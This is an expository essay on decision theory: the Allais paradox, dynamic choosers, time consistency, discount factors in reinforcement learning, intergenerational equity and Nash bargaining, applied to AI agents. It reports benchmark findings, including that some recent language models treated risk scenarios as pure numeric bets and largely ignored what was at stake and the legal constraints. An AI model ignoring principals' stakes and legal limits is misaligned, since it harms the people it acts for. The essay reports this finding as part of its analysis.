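With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for prizes of $0, $1 million and $5 million, the Allais options score 1 for a, 0.9901 for b, 0.0121 for c and 0.02 for d. The agent therefore prefers a to b and d to c, as most people in the experiments did. Buchak defends such preferences as a reasonable way of caring about the gamble as a whole.

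Under the theory, an agent's choices depend on how it groups its decisions. Suppose utility equals money, and a fair coin decides whether the agent wins 200 dollars or loses 100. With r(p) = p², the bet scores −25, so the agent refuses it. A hundred such bets together score about 4,150, so the agent accepts the bundle even though it would refuse each bet offered alone. An AI agent that makes thousands of small choices would therefore lose a lot by considering each one separately.

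### Four kinds of chooser

What happens to an agent that violates independence depends on how it relates later choices to earlier plans. Decision theorists distinguish these kinds of chooser:

- A **naive** chooser picks the plan that looks best now, but decides afresh at each later point.
- A **sophisticated** chooser predicts its later choices and ignores any plan that it won't carry out.
- A **resolute** chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, whatever it would later prefer.
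- An **updateless** chooser always follows the policy that looks best from a standpoint before any information arrived. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed this idea in 2009.

Suppose each of them has Buchak's preferences with the numbers above and faces Raiffa's urn. Each owns a ticket worth a million dollars whichever ball is drawn. If the ball is white, a dealer will offer to exchange the million for the gamble on five million, for a fee of 1,000 dollars. Before the draw, the dealer offers to stay away for 100 dollars.

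Before the draw, keeping the million scores 1 and planning to exchange it for the gamble scores about 0.99. After a white ball is drawn, keeping the million still scores 1, but the gamble scores about 1.65.

| Chooser | Before the draw | After a white ball | Result in dollars | Premise given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays nothing | Exchanges | 1 million (89%), 4,999,000 (10%) or a loss of 1,000 (1%) | Dynamic consistency |
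| Sophisticated | Pays 100 | Gets no offer | 999,900 for certain | Reduction |
| Resolute | Pays nothing | Refuses | 1 million for certain | Only live branches matter |
| Updateless | Pays nothing | Refuses | 1 million for certain | Only live branches matter |

The naive chooser ends up with a lottery that it ranked below a guaranteed million. A dealer can also build a *money pump* against it, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that is certain to leave it worse off. Suppose it starts with option b. Before the draw, it pays 100 dollars to swap b for a guaranteed million. If the ball is white, it pays another 1,000 to take the gamble after all. It ends up with what b would have given it, less 100 dollars if the ball is orange or 1,100 if it's white.

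The sophisticated chooser avoids that trap, but it pays 100 dollars because it doesn't trust itself to refuse the later offer, when it could have had a million dollars by refusing both. Gustafsson has constructed a money pump of this kind. A sophisticated chooser may also pay to avoid free information, as the economist Peter Wakker showed in 1988. If it could choose between a and b either before or after seeing the ball, it would give up as much as 9,900 dollars to choose before, assuming that utility is proportional to money up to a million.

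The resolute chooser keeps the full million but has to refuse an exchange that it would now prefer to make. Critics ask why a plan should bind an agent that no longer wants to follow it. Machina answers that the agent still cares about the risk it has already borne, so it doesn't prefer the exchange once it takes that risk into account.

The updateless chooser behaves the same way here, but doesn't need to have made a plan. A resolute AI agent that starts running only after the white ball appears has no earlier plan to keep, so it exchanges the million. An updateless agent in the same position still refuses, because refusing was the best policy before the draw. The drawback is that it acts on odds it knows are out of date.

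An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities doesn't face this conflict. It plans to exchange the million after a white ball and does so, because the value of a plan is the average of the values it will have after each possible draw.

### Coherence as a property of the whole package

The philosopher Brian Weatherson defends a *single-choice principle* for problems in which the agent has only one real choice. If it's rational to decide in advance to do something in a certain situation, it must be rational to do it when that situation arises. If the dealer doesn't offer to stay away, the agent in the urn problem has one choice, whether to exchange the million after a white ball is drawn. An agent who follows Buchak's formula would decide beforehand to keep the million, but would exchange it once the white ball was drawn. Weatherson argues that only r(p) = p avoids all such conflicts,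 which would reduce Buchak's theory to expected utility.

He concedes that breaking the principle doesn't by itself expose the agent to a sure loss. Anyone who agrees with Machina can also deny that the two questions are the same, since the earlier one is about the whole lottery and the later one is about only part of it. The single-choice principle therefore makes the disagreement clear, but it isn't much of an independent argument for either side.

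One contributor to an online forum argued in 2026 that it makes no sense to call a rule for scoring gambles coherent or incoherent on its own. The contributor argued that coherence can only be judged for three things together: how the agent scores a gamble, what it supposes would be different if it acted differently, and how its plans govern its later choices. The urn example supports this, because Buchak's formula led to a sure loss for the sophisticated chooser but not for the resolute one.

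In another example, the choice depends on both the scoring rule and the planning rule. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent 250 dollars, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. Suppose the coin lands tails. An expected utility maximizer that decides after seeing the toss refuses, because paying would only lose money. An updateless expected utility maximizer pays, because the policy of paying was worth 75 dollars on average before the toss. An updateless agent that uses Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² refuses, because the policy of paying scores −12.50 and refusing scores 0.

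Committing to a plan does offer a general protection. Suppose an agent considers every complete plan in a finite tree, never picks one that is worse than another in every state, and carries out its choice. The dealer's trades can't leave it worse off in every state than refusing them all would have, because refusing them all was one of the plans. But the protection covers only offers the agent foresaw. Richard Pettigrew, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Jason Konek also showed in 2025 that an agent using a risk-weighted rule may prefer to adopt a different rule if it gets to choose, and commitment doesn't solve this problem.

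### Tests of language models

In most tests of language models, newer models come closer to maximizing expected value, but few of these studies test independence directly. Tak and colleagues do, by checking whether a model's preference between two lotteries stays the same when both are mixed with a third. For example, a choice between 30 and 20 dollars becomes a choice between a 67 per cent chance of 30 dollars and a 67 per cent chance of 20 dollars, with 10 dollars otherwise in both cases. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the four axioms more often than those that didn't.

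However, the prompts told the models to maximize their monetary gain, and in this example one option is never worse than the other. A model that passes can follow that instruction, but it might still show the Allais pattern. Without such an instruction, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B still treated probabilities almost linearly, as independence requires. It almost never gambled when a prompt told it to express fear.

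Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, had models choose between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They asked about each of the 11 sure amounts 50 times and estimated the amount that each model valued as highly as the gamble. This amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as risk-neutral.

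Changes that shouldn't matter had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and less stable, and its estimate differed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the 11 amounts appeared together or separately. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the general trend to newer models calculating expected values. But all their gambles had even odds, and a model can treat a probability of one-half correctly and still distort the 1 per cent and 10 per cent chances that matter in the Allais choices.

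Other evidence suggests that some models do distort probabilities. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that models' choices mostly followed expected value, but that *prospect theory*, which allows for distorted probabilities and for losses weighing more than equal gains, fitted best for eight of nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the gamble 83.5 per cent of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and 10.8 per cent when it had the lower. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 31.9 and 22.8 per cent, and no theory fitted its choices well. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) warns against inferring a model's attitude to risk from a utility function that doesn't predict its choices.

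The trend hasn't always been towards expected utility. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave older models six questions on which people typically violate expected utility. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of them, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may be partly responsible. Asking the models to act as rational investors who use expected utility helped only modestly.

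Some results only appear to be violations. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), OpenAI's o3 favoured the risk-free option among three with equal expected values, although the problem stipulated a risk-neutral decision maker. A risk-neutral agent may choose any of the three. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models largely satisfied its axioms but did worst on "independence of irrelevant alternatives". That axiom concerns adding options to a menu, so the result has no bearing on lottery independence.

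Expected utility also requires transitivity, and actual choices don't always satisfy it either. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, five models compared moral principles in 12 sets of vignettes each, and only 36 of the 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 out of 12.

### What a model does and what it should do

These experiments describe behaviour, so they don't show that independence is a good requirement, any more than the Allais experiments show that it's a bad one. A model that obeys independence may still have the wrong aims. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's to test and train models without human labels, since a model's choices alone show whether some utility function and set of beliefs could explain them. He stresses that those beliefs and that utility function "could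 both be terrible".

Andrews also recommends testing consistency within one role at a time. An agent with several principals may rightly be cautious for one and bold for another, and pooling its choices would make this difference look like inconsistency.

Independence is also much weaker than risk neutrality. Suppose a retired woman can keep her savings of a million dollars or stake them on an even chance of 2.1 million or nothing. Maximizing expected money means taking the bet. But if her utility is the square root of her wealth in millions, keeping the savings has an expected utility of 1 and the bet only 0.72. Either choice is consistent with independence, but only keeping the savings suits her. This makes it somewhat worrying that, as Mikaelson and colleagues report, many of the newest models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, treated different scenarios as purely numerical bets and largely ignored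 what was at stake and any legal constraints.

A principal may have the Allais preferences herself. An agent can show her the ticket table, and she may change her mind once she sees the column that both options share. If she doesn't, the theorem doesn't give the agent authority to overrule her. The agent can follow her preferences safely if it agrees on a complete plan with her in advance and keeps to it, which is easier to guarantee for software than for a person. For unplanned choices, especially in trades with strangers, an agent that satisfies independence is safer, because it can decide afresh at each step without working against its earlier choices.

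## Requirements on choice over time

An agent can also go back on a plan as time passes, even if it learns nothing new. For example, someone may plan to wait an extra day next month to receive 110 dollars instead of 100, but then take the 100 when the day comes. Three different requirements apply to such cases, and economists have often treated them as one.

### Three conditions on dated rewards

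Write (x, t) for x dollars paid on date t, and ∼ₜ for indifference as the agent judges on date t. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines the conditions as follows, for any dates t and s and any delays d and e:

- **Stationarity.** (x, t + d) ∼ₜ (y, t + e) if and only if (x, s + d) ∼ₜ (y, s + e). Both payments move, but the date of judgement doesn't.
- **Time invariance.** (x, t + d) ∼ₜ (y, t + e) if and only if (x, s + d) ∼ₛ (y, s + e). The payments and the date of judgement move together.
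- **Time consistency.** (x, t + d) ∼ₜ (y, t + e) if and only if (x, t + d) ∼ₛ (y, t + e). Only the date of judgement moves.

An agent can satisfy any one of these three requirements and fail the other two. Each row below describes such an agent and its choices between $100 and $110 a day later.

| Agent | On day 0: 100 on day 0 or 110 on day 1 | On day 0: 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31 | On day 30: 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31 | Satisfies only |
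|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides a payment by 1.01 per day of delay when judging on day 0, but by 1.15 when judging on day 30 | 110 | 110 | 100 | Stationarity |
| Always divides a payment by 1 + 0.2 × the delay in days | 100 | 110 | 100 | Time invariance |
| Has rent due on day 30 and counts money that arrives by then double | 110 | 100 | 100 | Time consistency |

Stationarity requires the first two choices to match, time invariance the first and third, and time consistency the second and third. If two of these pairs match, so does the remaining one. Halevy's theorem, that any two of the conditions imply the third, has the same proof. Consider three judgements:

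- P: (x, t + d) ∼ₜ (y, t + e)
- Q: (x, s + d) ∼ₜ (y, s + e)
- R: (x, s + d) ∼ₛ (y, s + e)

Stationarity makes P equivalent to Q, time invariance makes P equivalent to R, and time consistency, with t and s exchanged, makes Q equivalent to R. Any two of these equivalences imply the third.

### Halevy's experiment

The usual explanation of broken plans is *present bias*, an extra preference for immediate rewards. The agent in the second row has this bias. Many studies look for it in a single session by checking whether people are less patient about today than about next month. But this difference reveals a broken plan only if people are time invariant, which most studies assumed without testing.

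Halevy asked first-year economics students in Canada all three questions. On the first day, they chose between 100 dollars at once and various amounts from 99 to 110 dollars a week later, then made the same choices with both payments moved back four weeks. Four weeks later, they chose again between 100 dollars at once and the various amounts a week later. Halevy recorded the amount at which each student became willing to wait. A coin toss decided whether the earlier or the later answers would count for the second pair of dates, so a cautious student might have repeated her answers to reduce her risk. A second version removed this motive by paying only for the later answers, without telling students beforehand what the second session would involve.

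| Conditions satisfied | Main experiment (117 students) | Second version (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| Stationarity only | 21% | 20% |
| Time invariance only | 10% | 10% |
| Time consistency only | 13% | 5% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

In the main experiment, 61 students were time inconsistent, and 25 of them had stationary preferences. Those 25 would not have looked unusual in a single session. Only three of the 117 students and five of the 59 fitted the textbook pattern of present bias with time invariance.

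These results are strong evidence against present bias as the main source of inconsistency, at least for money. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 became less patient as the payment approached, but 18 of those 37 had turned down every delayed payment on at least one list that offered immediate payment. Halevy suggests that such students were short of cash. In another study, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger found inconsistency in choices about effort but not about money. Halevy attributes the difference to the study's design, in which people made their first choices about effort in a laboratory and later ones online.

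The experiment also shows how to test an AI agent. Asking a language model about near and distant rewards tests only stationarity. To test time consistency, the tester has to keep the payment dates fixed and change the current date given to the model.

### Discounting at a constant rate

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked when a person who spreads a stock of goods over many years will keep to her plan. Suppose she multiplies the utility of consumption n years away by a weight λ(n). In 1956 she compares 1957 with 1958 using λ(1) and λ(2), but in 1957 she uses λ(0) and λ(1). If λ(0), λ(1) and λ(2) are 1, ½ and ⅓, 1957 counts one and a half times as much as 1958 when she makes the plan, and twice as much a year later. She therefore consumes more in 1957 than she planned. She will keep to her plan only if the ratio between successive weights is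 constant, so that λ(n) = kⁿ, which is called *exponential discounting*.

Strotz described three responses to the problem. A spendthrift doesn't notice it and behaves like the naive chooser in the urn example. Someone who notices it can behave like the sophisticated chooser, or she can restrict her later options in advance. Strotz did the latter when he took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant forgoing interest.

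His argument assumes that the weights depend only on delay. *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (Drouhin, 2017) shows that a person who weights calendar dates instead will also keep to her plan, whatever the weights are. The agent with rent due on day 30 is an example. So consistency alone doesn't require a constant rate.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived impatience in another way. His agent judges on only one date and ranks infinite programmes of consumption. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, corrected some technical faults and reduced the argument to two main axioms. In the notation used here, αβx is the programme that begins with α, then β, and continues as x, and ≽ means "at least as good as".

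- **Separability of the first two periods.** αβx ≽ γδx if and only if αβy ≽ γδy. What comes later doesn't affect trade-offs between today and tomorrow.
- **Stationarity.** αx ≽ αy if and only if x ≽ y. Dropping a shared first period and moving everything else forward changes nothing.

With some technical conditions, these axioms hold if and only if the agent ranks programmes by

u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …, with ρ between 0 and 1.

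Roughly, stationarity extends separability from the first two periods to every neighbouring pair. Because these pairs overlap, every set of periods is separable, and the value of a programme is a sum with one term for each period. Stationarity also requires the sum that starts in period 2 to rank programmes as the original sum does, so each period's term must be the same multiple ρ of the one before. One of the technical conditions, that a sufficiently remote future hardly affects preferences, keeps the sum finite and ρ below 1. The axioms therefore include a limit on concern for the distant future.

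### Why consistency matters more than stationarity

In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz grants that time consistency has some appeal but finds none in stationarity. Suppose you like an occasional glass of wine, but not every day. You want one today, because you had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, but you don't want one in ten days, because you will have had one the day before. This violates stationarity, because moving the choice ten days changes your preference. But your preferences are still time consistent, because when day 10 comes you still won't want wine.

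By Halevy's theorem, you must be violating time invariance, although your tastes haven't changed. Schwarz attributes this to time invariance ignoring what comes before and after. On both days you want wine if you haven't just had some. Halevy writes that he doesn't assume separability, but Schwarz replies that comparing two dated payments without mentioning the rest of the person's life does assume it. If preferences are over whole histories, including the past, time consistency and time invariance no longer imply stationarity.

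The argument from certain loss also supports consistency rather than stationarity. The second agent in the first table will pay a cent on day 0 to exchange 100 dollars on day 30 for 110 on day 31, and another cent on day 30 to reverse the exchange. It ends up with its original payment minus two cents. The first agent makes the same trades despite being stationary. The third agent doesn't, although it violates stationarity. An AI agent that pays a tenant's bills should behave like the third agent.

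Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and in a public office the decision makers are different people over time. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, asks what could justify a fixed schedule of discount rates when each new official has different tastes. In Webb's model, an official who decides on date a applies her own utility function to the whole future, with weights that depend only on the delay from a.

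The key step is to measure the weight of a period separately from the value of what happens in it. The test starts with two streams of outcomes that the official ranks equally, one with a mediocre outcome in period A and the other with the same outcome in period B. If she is still indifferent when the same better outcome replaces the mediocre one in both streams, A and B carry the same weight for her. Officials who disagree about which outcomes are better can still agree about the weights.

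*Time-tradeoff invariance* requires two equally weighted periods to remain equally weighted when the periods and the date of judgement move by the same amount. Webb proves that, under some basic conditions, this axiom holds if and only if the schedule of weights is fixed. A constant discount rate requires a further axiom, *time-tradeoff consistency*, under which the periods also keep equal weights when only the date of judgement moves.

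The United States discounts public projects at a constant 2 per cent a year, which satisfies both axioms. The United Kingdom violates time-tradeoff consistency because it uses 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years, 3 per cent up to year 75 and 2.5 per cent after that. Suppose a British official compares a benefit of 100 units in 40 years with one of 103.2 units in 41 years. At 3 per cent, the later benefit is worth more. Twenty years later, the benefits are only 20 and 21 years away, so the rate between them is 3.5 per cent and the earlier benefit is worth more.

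Webb's result is useful for AI agents whose principals revise their goals, because a developer can keep the discounting fixed while the goals change and test the discounting separately. The agent may still fail to finish what it starts, since a new goal can overturn an old plan even at a constant discount rate.

### Discount factors in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The standard objective is the expected value of

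r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₙ is the reward n steps ahead and γ is the *discount factor*. With γ = 0.99, a reward at step 100 counts for 0.37 of an immediate one, and a reward at step 1,000 for about 0.00004. A fixed factor builds in stationarity. As long as the agent uses the same factor and the same rewards at every step, it also satisfies time invariance, and hence time consistency.

| Feature of the objective | What would justify it |
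|---|---|
| Expected value | Lottery independence |
| A sum over steps | Separability between steps |
| The same factor at every step | Stationarity, or time invariance with time consistency |
| A factor below 1 | Little concern for the remote future, or a chance that the task ends |
| The value 0.99 | Usually only convenience |

Stationarity is easier to defend here than for wine because it applies to rewards rather than goods. A designer can include yesterday's wine in the agent's description of its situation and reward a glass only after a day without one. The same approach often restores separability, but it works only if the designer knows which parts of the past matter.

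An agent could satisfy the axioms for risk and those for time, maximizing expected utility at each date and discounting certain payments exponentially, yet use a different utility function for each. Webb (2023), in *Dynamic preference foundations of expected exponentially-discounted utility*, gives axioms for a rule that uses one utility function for both, when the agent receives a single outcome at an uncertain date. One of them is a version of the premise, from the argument about Raiffa's urn, that a choice depends only on what can still happen. Together with a strong form of time invariance, this axiom implies lottery independence. But a reinforcement learning agent may collect a reward at every step, and Webb notes that it is less clear that an agent should ignore earlier outcomes that it actually received.

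In 2019 the computer scientist Silviu Pitis used axioms for sequential choice to derive a more general objective, whose discount factor can vary with the agent's situation and action and can sometimes exceed 1. The axioms therefore don't require a single fixed factor, and a developer who imposes one needs a further reason.

In practice, a discount factor below 1 is used mainly because it keeps sums over an endless future finite and makes learning more stable. These are good engineering reasons, but they are unrelated to what the principal wants. A fixed factor can also have unintended effects when the time step changes. If a robot that makes ten decisions a second is upgraded to make a hundred, a factor of 0.99 per step makes it discount the future ten times as fast per second. Keeping its behaviour the same requires a factor of about 0.999.

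The discount factor γ can be interpreted as the chance that the task continues after each step. Maximizing discounted reward with γ = 0.99 is the same as maximizing total reward when the task has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each step. If the real chance of ending is much smaller, the agent neglects the future more than its principal would want. Developers can set γ to 1 for the many tasks that have a definite end, such as writing one answer.

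### Equal concern for all generations

A discount factor of 0.99 per year would give people living now about 23,000 times the weight of people living in a thousand years. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that all times should have equal weight. Strotz objected that equal weighting makes no sense for dividing a limited stock among infinitely many generations, since each generation's share would be zero.

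There is also a logical problem. Let a *stream* be an endless list of utilities, one for each generation. Two requirements seem modest:

- **Anonymity.** Exchanging the utilities of two generations leaves the value of a stream unchanged.
- **The strong Pareto condition.** A stream that is better for some generation and worse for none ranks higher.

Anonymity has to be limited to exchanges among finitely many generations. Suppose every even-numbered generation has utility 1 and the rest have 0. Raising generation 1 to utility 1 is an improvement by the Pareto condition. But both streams contain infinitely many 1s and 0s, so reordering all the generations at once can turn one into the other, and anonymity without the limit would rank them equally.

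Even with finite exchanges, Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no numerical score can satisfy both conditions if it is also continuous, which roughly means that tiny changes in utilities never make it jump. In 2003 the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that dropping continuity doesn't help, even if each generation's utility can only be 0 or 1. Their argument supposes that such a score exists:

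1. The fractions between 0 and 1 can be put in an endless list, so give each generation its own fraction. For any number p between 0 and 1, let U(p) be the stream in which generations with fractions below p have utility 1 and the rest have 0.
2. Let V(p) be the same stream with one more generation raised from 0 to 1. By the Pareto condition, V(p) scores higher than U(p).
3. Take a larger number q. Endlessly many fractions lie between p and q, so U(q) gives utility 1 to endlessly many generations that have 0 in U(p). Move the extra 1 in V(p) to one of these generations, which by anonymity doesn't change the score. U(q) is now at least as good for everyone and better for some, so it scores higher than V(p).
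4. Each p therefore has its own gap between the scores of U(p) and V(p), and no two gaps overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as there are numbers between 0 and 1. But the fractions can be listed and the numbers can't, which is a contradiction.

One could give up scores and require only a complete and transitive ranking. In 1980 the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that some such rankings satisfy anonymity and the strong Pareto condition. But his proof uses the *axiom of choice*, which lets mathematicians assert that an object exists without saying how to find it.

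Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that such a ranking can't be "explicitly described", so a developer can't program an agent to follow one. The usual axioms of economics and classical analysis don't settle whether one exists. Greinecker and Nielsen later found a counterexample to Zame's first theorem, but it doesn't affect the rest of his paper. In 2010 Luc Lauwers reached a similar conclusion by showing that any such ranking yields another object that nobody can construct.

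### Incomplete rankings and finite horizons

The most natural response is to accept a ranking that leaves some streams uncompared. Under an *overtaking criterion*, one stream is better than another if its running total eventually stays ahead. The stream 2, 0, 0, 0, … beats 0, 1, 0, 0, …, and still does if any two generations swap places in either stream.

The overtaking criterion can't compare the streams 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … because their running totals alternate in the lead forever. Lauwers (2010), in *Intergenerational equity, efficiency and constructability*, calls overtaking criteria highly incomplete. Strengthening anonymity makes more streams comparable, but he shows that a strongest form compatible with the Pareto condition can't be constructed. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, find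 that no numerical score can preserve the overtaking criterion, so it doesn't provide a reward to maximize.

An agent can still use an incomplete ranking by rejecting any plan that ranks below another available one and asking its principals about the rest. This is reasonable if such questions are rare. An agent that must make many quick choices needs some other way to decide between plans that the ranking does not compare.

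A finite horizon removes the conflict. With a million generations, for example, the sum of their utilities is a numerical score that satisfies both conditions. But generation 1,000,001 then counts for nothing, so the agent would see no harm in leaving that generation a ruined planet.

A better version replaces the fixed end date with the chance that humanity survives to each date. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, people living in a thousand years get a weight of 0.37. This is compatible with equal concern, because the weight measures how likely they are to exist, not how much they matter. The expected total is finite as long as the risk doesn't fall too quickly towards zero and utilities don't grow too fast. If the risk varies from one century to the next, the weights don't fall at a constant rate, so the agent's preferences aren't stationary. They are still time consistent,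 because surviving another year raises the weights of all later years in the same proportion.

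## Invariance to the scale of utility

Adding up the utilities of different generations makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same for each of them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't guarantee this, because they leave each agent's zero and unit arbitrary. Suppose a park has utility 3 for Ann and 0 for Bob, while a car park has utility 0 for Ann and 2 for Bob. The park has the higher total, 3 to 2. If we measure Bob's utility in units half as large, the car park has utility 4 for him and now has the higher total, although nobody's preferences have changed.

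### Which comparisons between people are meaningful

In 1970 Sen proposed a framework in which the group's ranking depends on everyone's utility functions and not only on their individual rankings. Invariance requirements specify which information in the utility numbers is meaningful. If it makes no sense to ask whether Ann gains more than Bob, changing the unit of Ann's utility alone must not affect the group's ranking. A rule can use less information when it has to ignore more of these changes.

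In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) combined several such requirements with the same few axioms. They assumed at least three options, a complete and transitive group ranking, and no limits on what people's utilities could be.

| Change that must not matter | Meaningful comparisons between people | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's utilities pass through her own increasing function | None | Dictatorship |
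| Each person's zero and unit change separately | None | Dictatorship |
| Each person's zero changes separately, but all units change together | Gains and losses | Utilitarianism |
| Everyone's utilities pass through the same increasing function | Levels | Leximin |
| All zeros change together, and so do all units | Gains, losses and levels | Several, including utilitarianism and leximin |

All the results use the strong Pareto condition and Arrow's independence, which here concerns people's utilities instead of their rankings. Together these axioms imply that the only thing that matters about an option is the list of utilities it gives people.

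If a rule may consider only two options at a time, it has two utilities for each person, say 3 and 1. Changing a person's zero and unit can turn these into any other two numbers in the same order, so the rule can use only their order. The problem is then the one in Arrow's theorem, and the only possible rules have a dictator. Requiring everyone's zero to shift by the same amount doesn't help if their units can still change separately, because two such changes in a row can shift each person's zero by a different amount.

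Adding anonymity as an axiom gives utilitarianism, which ranks options by total utility. Suppose two options give three people utilities of (1, 5, 3) and (4, 4, 1), which both total 9. Anonymity lets us sort each list, giving (1, 3, 5) and (1, 4, 4). Since each person's zero is arbitrary, we can subtract the smaller number in each place from both lists, leaving (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Sorting makes these identical, so the options rank equally. The same steps work for any two lists with equal totals, and the Pareto condition ranks a larger total higher. D'Aspremont and Gevers adapted this proof from Milnor's argument for Laplace's rule, with people in place of states.

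**Leximin**, applied to people instead of states, favours whoever is worst off. Suppose option x gives Ann 2 and Bob 8, option y gives Ann 1 and Bob 100, and everyone else is indifferent. If only levels are comparable, Bob's gain of 92 from y can't meaningfully be called larger than Ann's loss of 1, because an increasing function could turn 1, 2, 8 and 100 into 1, 2, 3 and 4. An axiom called *separability* lets the rule ignore people who are indifferent between all the options. The rule must then settle every such conflict the same way, either for the worse-off person or for the better-off one. The two options can't be tied, because raising Ann's 2 to 3 would preserve the tie, while the Pareto condition requires the change to count as an improvement. A last axiom rules out always favouring the better-off person, which leaves only leximin.

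Both rules have well-known drawbacks. Utilitarianism ignores how utility is distributed, and leximin lets a tiny gain for the worst-off person outweigh huge losses for a million others. The proofs derive these rules only by forbidding the use of some information. D'Aspremont and Gevers think that once we allow comparisons between people, the natural requirement is the one in the table's last row, which permits both rules. An invariance axiom can therefore show what information utilitarianism or leximin ignores, but it doesn't give us a reason to ignore that information.

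These requirements also apply to real changes in how much someone cares. If Ann comes to care twice as much about everything, her utilities double, just as they would under a new unit. If a rule's choices don't depend on her unit, they can't depend on this change either.

### Nash's bargaining solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) treated utilities as having no common scale and asked what deal two rational people should reach. If they fail to agree, they get a fixed *disagreement outcome*. Each possible deal is a point whose coordinates are the two people's utilities. They can also agree to a lottery between deals, so the set of points is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

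Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states the axioms in what is now the usual form:

- **Pareto optimality.** No other deal is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
- **Symmetry.** If exchanging the two people leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal utility.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing either person's zero or unit changes the numbers in the solution accordingly, so the deal itself stays the same.
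- **Contraction consistency.** Removing unchosen deals doesn't change the choice if the disagreement outcome stays the same.

Nash built scale invariance into his set-up instead of listing it. Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. It chooses the deal that maximizes the product of the two people's gains over disagreement,

(u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B),

where d_A and d_B are their utilities if they don't agree.

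For the proof, we choose zeros and units that put disagreement at (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product at (1, 1). No possible deal then has utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, points on the line from (1, 1) towards it would be possible, and those close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So all the deals fit inside a larger symmetric set whose edge is the line u_A + u_B = 2. In that larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1). Contraction consistency then selects (1, 1) in the original set, and scale invariance lets us restore the original zeros and units.

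Suppose A and B have 100 dollars to divide and get nothing if they disagree. A's utility is her share, x, and B's is the square root of the remainder, √(100 − x). The product of their utilities, x√(100 − x), is largest when A gets 66.67 dollars. Multiplying B's utility by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same division still gives the largest product. If they maximize the sum of their utilities instead, A gets 99.75 dollars with the original utilities but 75 dollars when B's is multiplied by ten.

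Nash's rule ignores both people's units, yet neither person is a dictator. This doesn't contradict the result about dictatorship, because the rule violates Arrow's independence: it compares two deals by measuring each person's gains from the utility of disagreement. A rule that ignores people's units has to measure utilities against something else in the problem. *Relative utilitarianism*, which Mori describes, avoids dictatorship in a similar way. It scales each person's utilities so that her worst option gets 0 and her best gets 1, then adds them up.

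Nash's rule favors the person with more bargaining power. If A could get 20 dollars without a deal, her share would rise from 66.67 to 73.33 dollars. The rule also gives less to people who avoid risk, and poor people often have good reason to avoid it. B gets less than half because her square-root utility makes her averse to risk. B could raise her share to 50 dollars by claiming that her utility is proportional to money, so an AI agent that mediates between two principals should be wary of using this rule on preferences that it can't check. The rule seems better suited to predicting a deal between equals than to deciding what is fair.

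### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Contraction consistency is the most disputed of Nash's axioms. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with *monotonicity* and showed that the resulting axioms also single out one rule. Monotonicity requires that a person doesn't end up worse off when new deals become available and the other person's best possible utility stays the same.

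Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose A and B each get 0 if they disagree, and the best possible deals lie on straight lines from (0, 100) to (75, 75) and from there to (100, 0), with A's utility listed first. Nash's rule selects (75, 75). New opportunities then move this boundary outwards to a straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 70). Whatever A gets, B can now get at least as much as before, but the rule selects (100, 70), which lowers B's utility from 75 to 70.

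Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives both people the same fraction of the largest gain each could hope for. If A and B divide 100 dollars, and A's utility equals her dollars while B's equals the square root of his, A gets 61.80 dollars and B gets 38.20. Each then has 61.8 per cent of their maximum utility, which is 61.8 out of 100 for A and 6.18 out of 10 for B.

| Rule | A's share in dollars | A's share if B's utility is multiplied by ten |
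|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.67 | 66.67 |
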